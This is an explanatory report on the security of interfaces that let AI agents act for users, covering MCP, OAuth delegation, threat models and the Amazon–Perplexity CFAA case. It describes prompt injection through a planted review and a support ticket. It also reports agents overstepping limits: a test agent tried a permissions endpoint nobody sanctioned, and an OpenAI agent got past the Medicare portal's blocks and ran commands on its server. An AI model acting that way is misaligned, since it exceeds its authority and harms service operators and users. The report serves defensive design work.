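# Security of application interfaces built for AI agents that act for users

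## How AI agents use services on a person's behalf

An AI agent is software built on a language model that plans and carries out actions in other systems to complete a task someone gave it, such as booking a table or paying a bill. The user is the person or organisation the agent acts for. The agent provider is the company or person that builds or runs the agent. Meta, for instance, runs a shopping agent called Muse. "Service" means both the application the agent acts on and the organisation that operates that application.

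Online services used to be designed for people using their pages and for programs written by other companies' developers. Since 2024, a growing number of shops and software firms have added agent-facing interfaces, which are sets of documented operations that an agent can call directly without opening a page. The main security problem is letting in agents that carry out customers' wishes while keeping out callers that use the same operations to steal or snoop.

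Agents also differ from older programs in how they get their instructions. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, South (2025) points out that clicking a button or submitting a form leaves a clear record of what the person meant to do. An agent works from free text, a forwarded email thread or a scanned invoice, and has to infer how much the user has allowed.

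### Three routes into a service

In the crudest method, the agent opens the service's website in a browser, reads the page, and clicks and types as a person would, often in a session where the user has already logged in. This needs no help from the service, so the agent can use almost any site, though not well. Walmart considers the method slow and error-prone on its own customer site, according to EconoTimes' *Walmart Prepares AI Shopping Gateway With Customer Purchase Controls* (2026). South warns that it also bypasses the controls that services have built for programs. Some services object to the method. Digiday's *Walmart is letting Meta's Muse shop its shelves* reports that Amazon blocked Muse from its shop in September 2026.

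The agent can instead call an ordinary application programming interface (API), the fixed set of requests that a service accepts from other software. Olvera (2025), in *The risks in the protocol connecting AI to the digital world*, compares APIs to doorways that each service builds to its own pattern. A developer has to learn each service's pattern and write code for it. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining UCP*, calculates that linking each of fifty shopping assistants to each of fifty retailers takes 2,500 separate connections.

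An agent-facing interface removes most of that work because each operation comes with a description that a language model can read and a schema that formally lists the accepted inputs. Yang and Hu (2026), in *The Agent in the Middle*, add that the interface determines which inputs the agent controls and how each call is tied to the user's identity. South notes that the tools agents call are often wrappers around existing APIs, so a flaw in the underlying system remains whichever route a request takes.

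An agent can combine these routes by working on a page made for people while calling operations that the page describes to it. PYMNTS's *Shopify Opens Store Checkouts to AI Agents* (2026) reported that on 28 September 2026 Shopify opened the checkouts of all its eligible merchants to agents that work in a browser. According to AI Central's *The Alexa Exception*, the checkout page gives the agent structured tools for reading the order, filling in fields and submitting it, but the buyer still has to confirm the total on the page.

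### Forms of agent-facing interface

An OpenAPI description is the easiest form of agent interface to build. OpenAPI is a standard format, older than agents, for listing an API's addresses and the parameters each one takes. An agent given this list gets roughly the same interface as a developer, including the original parameters.

AI agents most commonly use services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI applications with outside systems (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). The service runs an MCP server, which offers a list of tools. Each tool has a name, a plain-language description and an input schema. The model picks a tool and supplies the inputs, and the agent's software sends the call. For example, a file-saving tool described on the project's blog takes a folder identifier and a PDF of at most about 150 megabytes (Model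 Context Protocol, 2026).

In the MCP style, as Yang and Hu model it, each tool covers one whole workflow, such as reordering an item, and takes only the inputs that workflow needs. MCP itself doesn't require this design. Yang and Hu built interfaces in three different styles and delivered all of them over MCP, so you can infer little about how much a service exposes from the fact that it has an MCP server. How much it exposes considerably affects how many attacks succeed.

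In interfaces in the style of NLWeb, a Microsoft project, the agent sends a request as an English sentence and the service turns it into an operation. In Yang and Hu's version, a second language model on the service's side matches the sentence to one of a fixed set of intents, fills typed slots such as a product or a quantity, and drops any text that fits no slot.

Two more protocols are specifically for buying. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025 to connect ChatGPT with merchants' catalogues and checkouts. Google launched the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) on 11 January 2026, with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart as co-developers. UCP can run over MCP or an ordinary web API, so it doesn't compete with either.

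In Rijo's account, a UCP purchase begins with a profile that the shop publishes at a fixed address on its site. The profile lists what the shop supports (catalogue search, cart, checkout and so on) and which payment handlers it accepts. Every request from the agent carries a header that points to a similar profile for the agent's platform. The shop uses only the capabilities that both profiles list, in the newest version that both support. The agent then opens a checkout session with a list of items, and the shop, which remains the legal seller throughout, returns totals and a status. In Google's demonstration, the price of a $35 bouquet is sent as the whole number 3500, in cents, and a discount code reduces the total to 3150.

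### How far deployment has got

MCP is widespread, judging by download and server counts. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the MCP developer kits, four times the level at the start of the year, and more than 950 servers in the directory for its assistant Claude. These are the company's own figures, and because developers and build machines download the kits, the download count is a poor measure of how many people use agents.

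Interfaces for agents appear to be much less common on the open web. In spring 2026, the network company Cloudflare scanned the 200,000 most visited domains, after filtering out sites that agents would have no use for. Fewer than 15 published either of two files that tell an agent which interfaces a site offers (Jesus and Morrison, *Introducing the Agent Readiness score. Is your site agent-ready?*). I would not conclude that fewer than 15 sites have an interface, since a service can run an MCP server without publishing such a file, and the format of one of the two was still a draft.

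In September 2025 Stripe announced Instant Checkout, which let people buy goods from Etsy sellers in the United States inside ChatGPT, with over a million Shopify merchants to follow. By March 2026 OpenAI was winding it down. Forrester attributed this to lacklustre performance, while OpenAI, in a statement quoted by Grocery Dive, cited a lack of flexibility and said it would let merchants use their own checkouts. Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026) reports that, in the same month, Gap agreed to sell directly inside Google's Gemini through a new protocol, while other retailers let people browse in the chat but handled payment themselves.

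On 21 October, Walmart introduced the Walmart Agent Gateway as a beta for companies and developers (*Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers*, 2026). Digiday reported that a connector for Muse, built on MCP, would open on 24 November. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) cites a forecast by the research firm eMarketer that agents will complete only $1.44 billion of American online retail sales from end to end in 2026. It also cites a Gartner survey in which 30% of senior marketing leaders had designed interfaces or workflows for agent transactions, and an Okta survey in which 67% of consumers were unlikely to let an agent finish a purchase without review.

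### Ana reorders her water filters

Suppose Ana has an account at an online shop where she has bought water filters. She asks her agent to reorder them and spend at most $40. The shop runs an MCP server with three tools, which search past orders, open a checkout and place the order.

Before the agent can use the shop's services, the shop needs authentication, which establishes who is calling, and authorization, which decides what that caller may do. South splits authentication into two parts because the shop must identify the agent software, and must also identify Ana and record what she wants to delegate. The usual mechanism is OAuth, a standard for granting one application limited access to an account at another. The agent provider sends Ana to the shop's sign-in page. She logs in there, so the agent never receives her password, and then reads and approves a list of the permissions that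 the provider requests. The shop then issues an access token, a digital credential that lets its holder call the service within stated limits. These limits include scopes, which are labels for the kinds of action the token permits, such as "read orders" or "place orders".

Her sentence then becomes an order in the following steps.

1. The agent provider's software passes the sentence to the language model, together with the descriptions of the shop's tools.
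2. The model produces a call that searches past orders for "water filter". The provider's software attaches Ana's token and sends the request to the shop.
3. The shop's MCP server checks that the token is genuine, unexpired and good for reading orders. It finds the customer to whom the shop issued it, queries the database for that customer's orders, and returns a product number and an old price of $36.
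4. The model calls the checkout tool with the product number and a quantity of one. The shop looks up today's price, adds delivery and returns a total of $38.90.
5. The model compares $38.90 with $40 and calls the tool that places the order. The shop checks the scope again, and also checks that this particular checkout belongs to Ana. (That last check is object-level authorization: may this user perform this action on this record?) It charges her saved card and writes the order to the database.
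6. The shop returns an order number, and the agent reports the purchase to Ana.

Ana sees her request, the final report and whatever the agent shows her in between. The agent provider can see nearly everything, including her request, every call the agent makes and every answer it receives, along with any past purchases those answers contain. Olvera says that once a user connects an account, email and documents enter the model's working memory, where the provider may be able to see them. A service can limit what the provider sees by returning less data. In Digiday's example, Walmart can help Muse identify a customer's usual brand of milk without handing over the whole purchase history.

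The shop receives three requests. Based on a sample request in mcp.directory's *MCP 2026-07-28*, each would contain a token, a tool name, the tool's arguments, and the client's self-reported name and version. The requests don't include Ana's sentence. They also omit her $40 limit, because none of the shop's tools has a field for it. If the model had misread the limit as $400 and ordered ten packs, the order would have looked normal to the shop.

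### Acting as Ana and acting for Ana

Instead of using the token, Ana could have given the agent a browser in which she was already logged in, a workaround that Jesus and Morrison call "arguably unsafe". The shop's records would then show that Ana made the search, the payment and the confirmation herself. This is impersonation, meaning that the agent acts as the user and the service can't tell the two apart. The word doesn't imply fraud here, since Ana agreed to it. The shop couldn't block the agent without also blocking Ana, and if she later disputed the order, it would have no record that software placed it.

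Under delegation, the agent acts for the user under its own identity, and both appear in the record. South argues that delegation should replace impersonation, and that agents should prove what the user has delegated to them and remain identifiable as separate from the user. Walmart's Agent Profiles take a similar approach, giving each agent its own profile inside the customer's account. The customer can tell the agent's purchases from her own, require approval for each one or set a spending limit, and switch the agent off.

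A token alone doesn't guarantee delegation. South observes that MCP has not fully standardised how a server proves its authority to the systems behind it, and that many services rely on custom arrangements. For example, the MCP server at Ana's shop might connect to the order database with one master credential that gives access to every customer's records. The database could then identify the server, but not Ana or her agent.

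That arrangement is also prone to a classic security failure, the confused deputy, in which someone gets a program to use its legitimate powers for the wrong party. If the MCP server fetches any order number a caller supplies, without the object-level check, a customer can enter a stranger's order number and read that person's address. The agent can become a confused deputy too. Someone might write in a product review that assistants reading the page should add a gift card to the basket and send it to a certain email address. An agent that obeyed would spend Ana's money for the reviewer. This attack, in which text placed in content an agent reads makes it follow someone else's instructions, is called prompt injection.

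A shop can't tell from a valid order call whether the caller is honest. Ana's agent may send the call because she asked for filters or because a planted review steered it, and a thief who copied her token could send the same call. The customer may also be the attacker. Yang and Hu study this case, in which a malicious user with their own account tells an agent to exploit a flaw in the service. In all of these cases, the token is genuine, the scope fits and the arguments match the schema.

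## Ways an agent interface is abused

A threat model describes who might harm a system, what they want and what they can already reach. Ana's shop needs one before it chooses safeguards, because several kinds of caller can send a valid order, and a check that stops one kind may not stop another.

### Four kinds of caller

The table separates the callers by what they hold and what the service can observe. For each caller, the last column lists a safeguard that looks sensible but does nothing against them.

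| Caller | Credentials it holds | What the service sees | Useless safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious user with an ordinary agent | The user's own account and a properly issued token | A known agent working for a real customer | Asking the user to approve |
| Malicious or impostor agent | Accounts its operator opened, a stolen token, or a token from a deceived user | Well-formed calls under whatever name the agent gives itself | Trusting the agent's self-reported name |
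| Honest agent hijacked by prompt injection | An honest user's genuine token | A known agent working for a real customer | Stronger proof of who the user and agent are |
| Honest agent that goes beyond its task | A genuine token, often broader than the task needs, or none at all | Sometimes a refused request, then an attempt by another route | Filtering out planted instructions |

Suppose a customer, Ben, wants to read other people's orders. He opens an account at the shop in his own name and connects the same popular agent that Ana uses. The shop signs him in properly and issues a token with the usual scopes. If the shop requires him to approve each action, he does, since he is only confirming his own requests. Checking that the agent is genuine doesn't help either, because it is genuine and is doing what he asked.

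The shop has reason not to count on the language model inside the agent to refuse Ben's request. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed 274 papers, found that a model's safety training doesn't fully carry over once developers give it tools, memory and room to act on its own. Most of the attacks in the survey succeed even when the attacker can only send requests and read the answers, so Ben would need no inside knowledge of the agent. Researchers tend to publish attacks that work, so the survey is a poor guide to how often a current commercial agent would refuse. Any refusal would also happen in the agent provider's software, which the shop can neither inspect nor adjust. The shop does control the object-level check on each order number, which stops Ben whatever his agent agrees to do.

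An impostor agent pretends to be another provider's agent, which is easy over MCP because each client reports its own name. A malicious agent can also operate under its own name. Its provider might offer a free bargain-hunting assistant, wait for real customers to sign in and approve the permissions it requests, and then use their tokens for its own purposes. Those tokens are as valid as any other customer's. If the confirmation screen belongs to the agent's own app, the agent can show the customer one order and submit another. Rules in the tool descriptions, such as an instruction to ask before paying, work only if the agent's maker chooses to follow them.

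*The Edge of Agency* (2025) by Zavodchik, a security researcher at the network company Akamai, calls one business built on such agents "vibe scraping". The operator sets a goal, such as buying up exclusive stock or collecting a competitor's data, and the agent works out how to achieve it. Legitimate and malicious agents often use the same tools, access patterns and APIs, so traffic alone is weak evidence of intent. Akamai sells products to tell them apart, but the post gives no measurements of how well they work.

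When prompt injection hijacks a legitimate agent, the agent's requests still carry valid credentials. Willison (2025) describes a demonstration by the security firm Cato against the MCP server of Atlassian, which makes software for handling support tickets. An outsider, who needs no internal account, files a ticket containing malicious instructions. An employee later asks an AI assistant connected through MCP to work on the ticket. The assistant follows those instructions using the employee's access, and either copies internal data into the ticket, where the outsider can read it, or alters internal records. The demonstration was a proof of concept, so it is evidence that the attack can work but not that it has been used against anyone.

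A stronger sign-in would not have helped, because the right employee was using the right assistant. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, explain the gap by separating the record of who passed authority to whom from the record of where each piece of content came from. A token covers only authority, so it contains nothing about the ticket that led the agent to make the call. Asking for approval is useless against Ben, but it has some value here because an honest employee who reads the prompt may notice an action she never wanted.

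An agent can also exceed its authority with no attacker involved. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, Vivek Vuppala, who builds AI products for companies, describes his own team's test of an assistant that could file requests for access to company systems. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was out and that the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the agent skipped the request it was supposed to file and tried the endpoint that changes permissions. Nobody had told it to do this, and a filter for planted instructions would have found none. Vuppala doesn't name the company or report whether the call succeeded, and a single test can't show how common this behavior is.

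Vuppala proposes that the application enforce the limit by refusing such a call, whether a deadline, a misleading document or the agent's own reasoning led to it. The refusal would also apply to Ben, whatever his motive.

### What helps honest agents also helps abusers

An attacker who uses a shop's web pages has to discover what the site can do and which fields matter. An agent-facing interface lists this for legitimate agents, and an attacker can use the same list to find the operations that return personal data or move money.

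Stable inputs also help both developers and attackers. In *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, Marro and Torr (2025) call older web automation programs brittle and add that a small change in a page's code can still break an agent's work. A service that keeps its field names fixed spares developers those repairs, but a method of abuse that works once will probably keep working too.

Web pages slow programs down with sign-in screens, confirmation pages and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to tell people from software. A direct call to an API skips most of these steps, but it isn't clear how much protection is lost. Marro and Torr conclude from agents' improving results on CAPTCHAs that pages made for people can't effectively keep machines out, though they accept that working through pages is less efficient than calling an API. If they are right on both counts, these steps limit the volume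 of abuse more than they prevent it.

An agent can easily chain calls to an interface because the answers come back in labelled fields, and it can put a value from one answer straight into the next call. It also has many operations to chain. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 tools that developers created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, a growing share of which take actions. An agent can combine tools from several organisations, so a chain may run through three services, each of which receives only its own part of the calls.

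A service can't remove these features without blocking Ana's agent too, but it can decide which operations to offer and how much data each one returns.

### Permitted reads that add up to a profile

Suppose a 400-person company runs staff software with an interface for agents. Any employee may call three read operations, which return a colleague's team and role, the hours when a colleague is free or busy (without meeting titles), and the name of whoever is covering a colleague's tasks. All three are obviously useful for planning work.

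An employee asks an agent to run the three operations for everyone and point out anything unusual. One colleague is busy every second Tuesday morning, and someone else covers her tasks for the two days after each one, until a date in spring. The agent suggests she is having a course of medical treatment. The guess may be wrong, but the employee now has a health profile of a named person, and none of the operations was meant to reveal anything about health.

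Checking all 400 people takes 1,200 reads. A person clicking through the software at half a minute per page would need ten hours, while an agent making five calls a second would need four minutes.

The employee may see each record, so every read in the chain passes the token, scope and object-level checks, and only the combination of reads causes harm. Surapani and colleagues set out seven requirements for authorizing agents. They single out "aggregation bounds", which limit what a series of permitted calls may add up to, as a requirement that existing mechanisms don't meet.

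A cap on the number of calls would be a crude substitute. It would catch the sweep of the whole company but could miss a profile of one colleague, which might take only three reads. A cap low enough to prevent that would also block a manager's agent planning holiday cover. Zavodchik proposes looking for valid calls in patterns that depart from the expected workflow, but this has the same weakness here because the manager's agent and an agent used for snooping make nearly the same calls. The manager's agent might even assemble the profile by accident and include it in a report.

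### Incidents at Asana and Medicare

Asana, which makes project-planning software for companies, introduced an MCP server in early May 2025 so that assistants such as ChatGPT could query its customers' work data, TechRadar reported. On 4 June the company found a bug that could have let users of the server see data from other organisations. According to Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025), this data could have included task details, comments and uploaded files, within the limits of the MCP user's permissions. Asana estimated that the bug affected about 1,000 customers.

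In an email quoted by UpGuard, Asana told those customers that it had immediately taken the server down and fixed its code. Customers could ask for logs of their own MCP users' activity, and Asana told them to review what they had accessed in recent weeks and delete anything that wasn't theirs.

This incident did involve an agent-facing interface, but it required no break-in and none of the four callers. An employee asking an ordinary question through an agent that was working as intended could have received another company's files. The threat model therefore has to include the service's own failures to keep customers' data separate, which checks on the caller would not correct.

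In the Medicare incident, an agent misbehaved without using an agent-facing interface. Its target was a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, which researchers and academics use to look up aggregate figures. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and messages that a minister tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the safeguards typical of public models was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare portal.

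In an email to the agency that runs Medicare, OpenAI wrote that the model had got the server to run its commands by submitting them through the portal's public reporting tool, and that it had not needed a private login. The model read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials. Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the portal had clearly blocked the agent and that the agent had found a way around the blocks, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. His deputy, Richard Marles, described the impact as relatively minor.

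The government did not notice the access. OpenAI had documented it internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of evaluation and training runs, and emailed the agency on 10 September, 83 days after the event. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the official investigation would also examine why government systems failed to detect the breach.

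The agent had no token, so the agency had no scope to narrow or credential to revoke. The weakness was an ordinary vulnerability in an old public server. The case is still good evidence that an agent with a harmless assignment may try to get around a refusal, and that such an agent can reach a service that never offered access to agents.

Vuppala's test agent called an endpoint of a company application. This case is harder to classify because Vuppala does not say whether anyone had published that endpoint for agents to use.

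### Whether a dedicated interface is safer than pages

Advocates of a dedicated interface can argue that it reduces risk because the service can limit what agents do through it, log their activity and revoke their access. This argument can start from Marro and Torr's claim that a sufficiently advanced agent can replicate any computer interaction open to a person, so a platform that withholds an interface will still receive agents on its pages. If so, the service can't keep agents out and can only choose between the two routes. Their position paper is about competition between platforms, however, and doesn't measure which route is safer.

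Narrowing what an agent can do is the strongest of the three advantages. An agent in Ana's logged-in browser can do whatever Ana can do there, including changing her delivery address or password. The shop can leave those operations out of its agent interface. Asana's developer documentation describes another kind of limit. Developers register an app before connecting an agent and can restrict that app to specific workspaces.

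A narrow interface protects customers only from the agents that use it. Ben can keep using the shop's web pages if they let him do more than the interface does. The shop could try to block agents from those pages. Marro and Torr mention one such defence, Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth, which leads suspected AI crawlers through decoy pages of nonsense. They expect services to adopt harsher measures as automation spreads. An agent-facing interface makes blocking easier to justify, since honest agents can use the interface instead, but it doesn't make hostile agents easier to recognise.

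Logging is an advantage if the record identifies both the agent and the user. Browser session logs don't, and neither do the logs of some dedicated interfaces. Vuppala describes companies that let an agent use a shared administrator account to make a demonstration work. No record then shows who requested or approved a change. The logs Asana offered after its bug were more useful because each customer could check what its own users might have seen.

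Asana's response also shows the value of being able to revoke access. The company could take down its MCP server as soon as it found the bug, and according to UpGuard, it planned to have customers reconnect manually once the server returned. A service that agents use only through its web pages has no equivalent way to shut them off. But the bug was in the MCP server itself, so the new interface also created the exposure, which lasted about a month.

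Calling the interface is probably safer for Ana than handing over a logged-in browser, provided that the shop excludes account settings from it and doesn't run it on a master credential. The interface also gives Ben another way in, which is faster than using the pages. The shop's overall risk depends on how many honest customers move to the interface and whether its checks are at least as strict as those on the pages.

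Researchers could settle much of this by giving agents the same accounts and tasks on one service through both routes. Some users would make honest requests, others would attempt abuse, and some records would contain planted instructions. The researchers would measure the number of successful attacks, the data or money lost per hour, the time operators took to notice and stop each attack, and the number of honest tasks that still finished. Yang and Hu ran a different test, comparing styles of agent interface with one another.

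Even a good trial would not show how attackers choose between a service's web pages and its agent interface. To show this, services would have to publish incidents per million agent sessions for both, from before and after the interface opened. If total losses rose after the opening while the number of customers using agents stayed level, the new interface would be the likely cause. If losses on the pages fell without a matching rise on the interface, that would support building one.

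## Deciding whose permission an agent needs

Ana's shop invited her agent by publishing an interface for it. Most services have not invited agents, and a few have told them to stay away. If a customer sends an agent anyway, the service has to decide whether the customer's permission is enough or the agent also needs permission from the service.

### Three answers

On one view, the user's permission is enough. Ana is already allowed to open every page and place every order that her agent would, so the agent gives nobody new power over the shop. People have always chosen their own browsers without needing each shop to approve them. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, joined the digital-rights group EFF in supporting the agent's maker in the main American case on the question (*Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation*, 2026).

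The Knight First Amendment Institute, which joined the ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), points out that journalists and researchers use scrapers and browser extensions to study platforms, and that many of these tools rely on users volunteering access to their accounts. If a platform could make such tools unlawful by withholding permission, it could stop people from investigating it.

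The opposing view is that the service may refuse the agent. In a statement on the same case, Amazon argues that an app that buys from other businesses should operate openly and respect each business's decision whether to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. Ana can authorize an agent to act for her, but the servers and support staff belong to the shop, which also has to deal with any wrong order or stolen account. The shop can't protect her from software it can't detect. The News/Media Alliance (2026), a publishers' trade group, filed a brief supporting Amazon.

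Dual authorization is the rule that an agent needs permission from both the user and the service. The best argument for it is that each knows things the other doesn't, so neither can consent for the other. For example, a user knows what she wants the agent to buy, while the shop knows how much traffic its systems can handle and which agents have caused trouble.

A right to refuse and a rule of dual authorization both give the service a veto, but they differ when the service says nothing. Suppose a bakery takes orders on its website and has never thought about agents. A right to refuse lets Ana's agent order a cake until the bakery objects, while dual authorization makes the agent wait for the bakery to agree, which could take most small businesses a very long time.

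### Amazon's case against Comet

Comet is a web browser made by Perplexity, an AI startup. It runs on the user's computer and has an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop on request. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not enter the Amazon store.

Much of the dispute was about whether Perplexity should label the Assistant's requests. Browsers send websites a short piece of text, the user-agent string, which names the software making the request. Perplexity chose not to use it to show when the Assistant was active. Amazon wanted the label and said it would use it to block the Assistant. An agent provider has an obvious reason not to identify its agent when the only result would be that the agent is blocked.

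According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon's complaint alleges that Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 to keep Comet out of customers' private accounts, and that within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that got around it. Amazon then contacted Perplexity's chief executive twice in September.

In a cease-and-desist letter of 31 October, Amazon (2025) complained that Comet worsened the shopping experience, for example by not offering customers the option to add an item to a delivery already on its way. Amazon also wrote that Perplexity's terms gave it broad rights to collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for their security. According to Insurance Journal (2025), Perplexity replied that credentials stay on the user's device and never reach its servers. Both statements could be true,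 since a company can reserve a right it doesn't use. Perplexity added that Amazon cared more about showing people ads than about making shopping easier.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute. The CFAA carries criminal penalties but also lets companies sue. Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, or beyond what it was authorized to do, and by doing so obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

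On 9 March 2026 the district court granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. It found that Amazon had not authorized the access and that the users' permission made no difference. By 17 March two judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had suspended the order, according to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026).

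The district court had a precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). People had given their Facebook log-ins to Power, a company that gathered several social networks in one place. Facebook told Power to stop, but Power carried on. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the Ninth Circuit held that a platform may revoke a third party's access even if users willingly shared their credentials, and that continuing after a cease-and-desist letter is unauthorized access. The judges imagined someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe-deposit box and then walks into the bank with a shotgun. He needs the friend's permission to open the box and the bank's permission to be in the building. If Ana is the friend and the shop is the bank, needing both permissions is very close to dual authorization.

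### Why the appeals court sided with Perplexity

On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that no federal appeals court had previously considered how the CFAA applies to AI agents. The three judges did not decide whose authorization counts, because they held on an earlier element that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers at all.

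The Supreme Court defined access in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) as entering a computer system or a part of one. The CFAA punishes "whoever" does this intentionally, and the Ninth Circuit read that word as referring to a person. It concluded that the Assistant, however advanced, is a tool, so the user is the one who enters, with the Assistant's help.

They also looked at how the Assistant works, which Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* describes. When a user asks it to shop, it takes screenshots of the browser on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity. Perplexity's servers send back instructions, such as what to click next, and the user's computer carries them out. Only that computer communicates with Amazon. Power's systems, by contrast, had caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's computer.

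The judges also distinguished *Meta v. BrandTotal*, for nearly the opposite reason. That case concerned a browser extension that collected only data Meta had already sent to the user. The Assistant does more than passively collect data, so neither side had an older case that matched exactly.

The rule of lenity requires courts to read a truly ambiguous criminal statute in the way that avoids liability. The judges applied it here because, under Amazon's theory, Perplexity was hacking Amazon, and any customer who asked the Assistant to buy toothpaste could be guilty of helping. They thought it unlikely that Congress had intended this. The California statute defines access more broadly, but the court held that it also depends on which person accessed the computer or caused the access, so that claim was likely to fail too.

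If the Assistant is a tool and not a person, somebody else must have used it to enter Amazon's servers. On that point alone, it could have been Perplexity as easily as the user, because the definition of "whoever" that the court cited includes companies (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). At the hearing, Judge Eric Tung had described a case in which the user gives Perplexity the key and Perplexity goes in, according to a report carried by Stockopedia. The evidence that it was the user is mostly the route of the traffic, along with the user's request for the purchase. An agent provider can change that route with a software update.

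The judges also found Amazon's argument about harm weak. Amazon had argued that the Assistant might not find customers the best price or product. The judges found this abstract, and thought that people who chose to use the Assistant would blame it rather than Amazon. They considered the evidence of cybersecurity risk limited. They were judging the evidence Amazon had presented by that stage, so another service with records of fraud or outages might make a stronger case.

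### What the ruling left open

The judges' holding concerns one word in two statutes, as applied to the Assistant's dealings with Amazon on the evidence so far. They said they were not creating a legal regime for agents. They expressly left aside tort claims (civil claims for wrongful harm) and did not rule out claims for breach of contract. Cooley adds that the result might differ if the AI company controlled its agent more closely or if its servers contacted the website directly.

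Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy's article, expects courts to examine what each provider does to help its users. Nobody yet knows how much help makes the provider the legally relevant actor. He cites a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster sued RMG, a company that provided software that brokers used to grab scarce tickets. In Goldman's reading, the brokers operated the software, yet Ticketmaster won against RMG on several legal theories. Amazon might still win against Perplexity on other legal theories.

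In a footnote, the Ninth Circuit added that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service with users. Amazon's Conditions of Use already require agents to identify themselves, according to a passage of the complaint quoted by Educated Guesswork, a technical blog. But a contract binds only those who agree to it. Ana agreed to the shop's terms when she opened her account, but her agent's provider may never have agreed to them. The ruling therefore pushes a service towards enforcing its rules against its own customers. Few shops will want to do this, because closing Ana's account over an agent she thought was harmless would mean losing her business.

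Losing the appeal also didn't oblige Amazon to serve agents. On 20 September, less than seven weeks later, it began blocking Muse, the Meta agent that Walmart has agreed to admit. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Meta had declined a request to remove Amazon from Muse. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorized agent violated the conditions they had agreed to. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had said at launch that passwords go into secure storage, which Muse can use without seeing them.

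Amazon petitioned the full Ninth Circuit on 18 August to rehear the case, according to FindLaw (2026). *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* (Konnath, 2026) quotes a filing in which Amazon called the Assistant "uniquely reckless". The court denied the petition on 10 September and left the ruling in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. Amazon then filed an amended complaint in the district court, disclosed on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted.

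*Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that at a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that a claim about actions by Perplexity's employees might be viable. By 1 December, the judge had dismissed part of the amended complaint but allowed Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). Surviving a motion to dismiss means only that the claims are worth hearing. But if Amazon can show that the mobile version reaches its store from Perplexity's servers, the main factual basis of the August ruling would not hold for those devices.

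### Whether the reasoning reaches an agent-facing interface

The August ruling concerned an agent that used pages made for people, without the service's consent, from the customer's own computer. An agent-facing interface can differ on all three points. When Ana's agent reorders her filters, the agent provider's servers usually call the shop directly, using a token the shop issued after Ana approved the connection.

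The table applies the court's reasoning to four arrangements. The Ninth Circuit has ruled only on the one in the top row, and only preliminarily. The other rows are inferences.

| Arrangement | Who contacts the service | Has the service agreed? | Likely position under the CFAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent in a browser on the user's computer | The user's computer | No | The user accesses the service, and the provider probably doesn't |
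| Agent in a browser on the provider's servers | The provider | No | Unsettled, but closer to *Power Ventures* |
| Agent-facing interface with a valid token | Usually the provider | Yes, within the token's limits | The provider probably accesses the service, with authorization |
| The same interface after the service has banned the provider, which carries on with other credentials | Usually the provider | No longer | Closest to *Power Ventures* |

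An agent provider that moves from pages to an interface therefore gives up its best defence under the August ruling, that it never touched the service's computers. In exchange it gets something better, which is the service's permission. The exchange is good for the provider as long as the permission lasts. Once the service withdraws it, the provider can't easily claim that Ana's consent is enough, because *Power Ventures* is still good law in the Ninth Circuit and its facts are uncomfortably similar. (If the agent runs as a program on Ana's laptop and calls the interface from there, the provider could still argue that she is the one who enters.)

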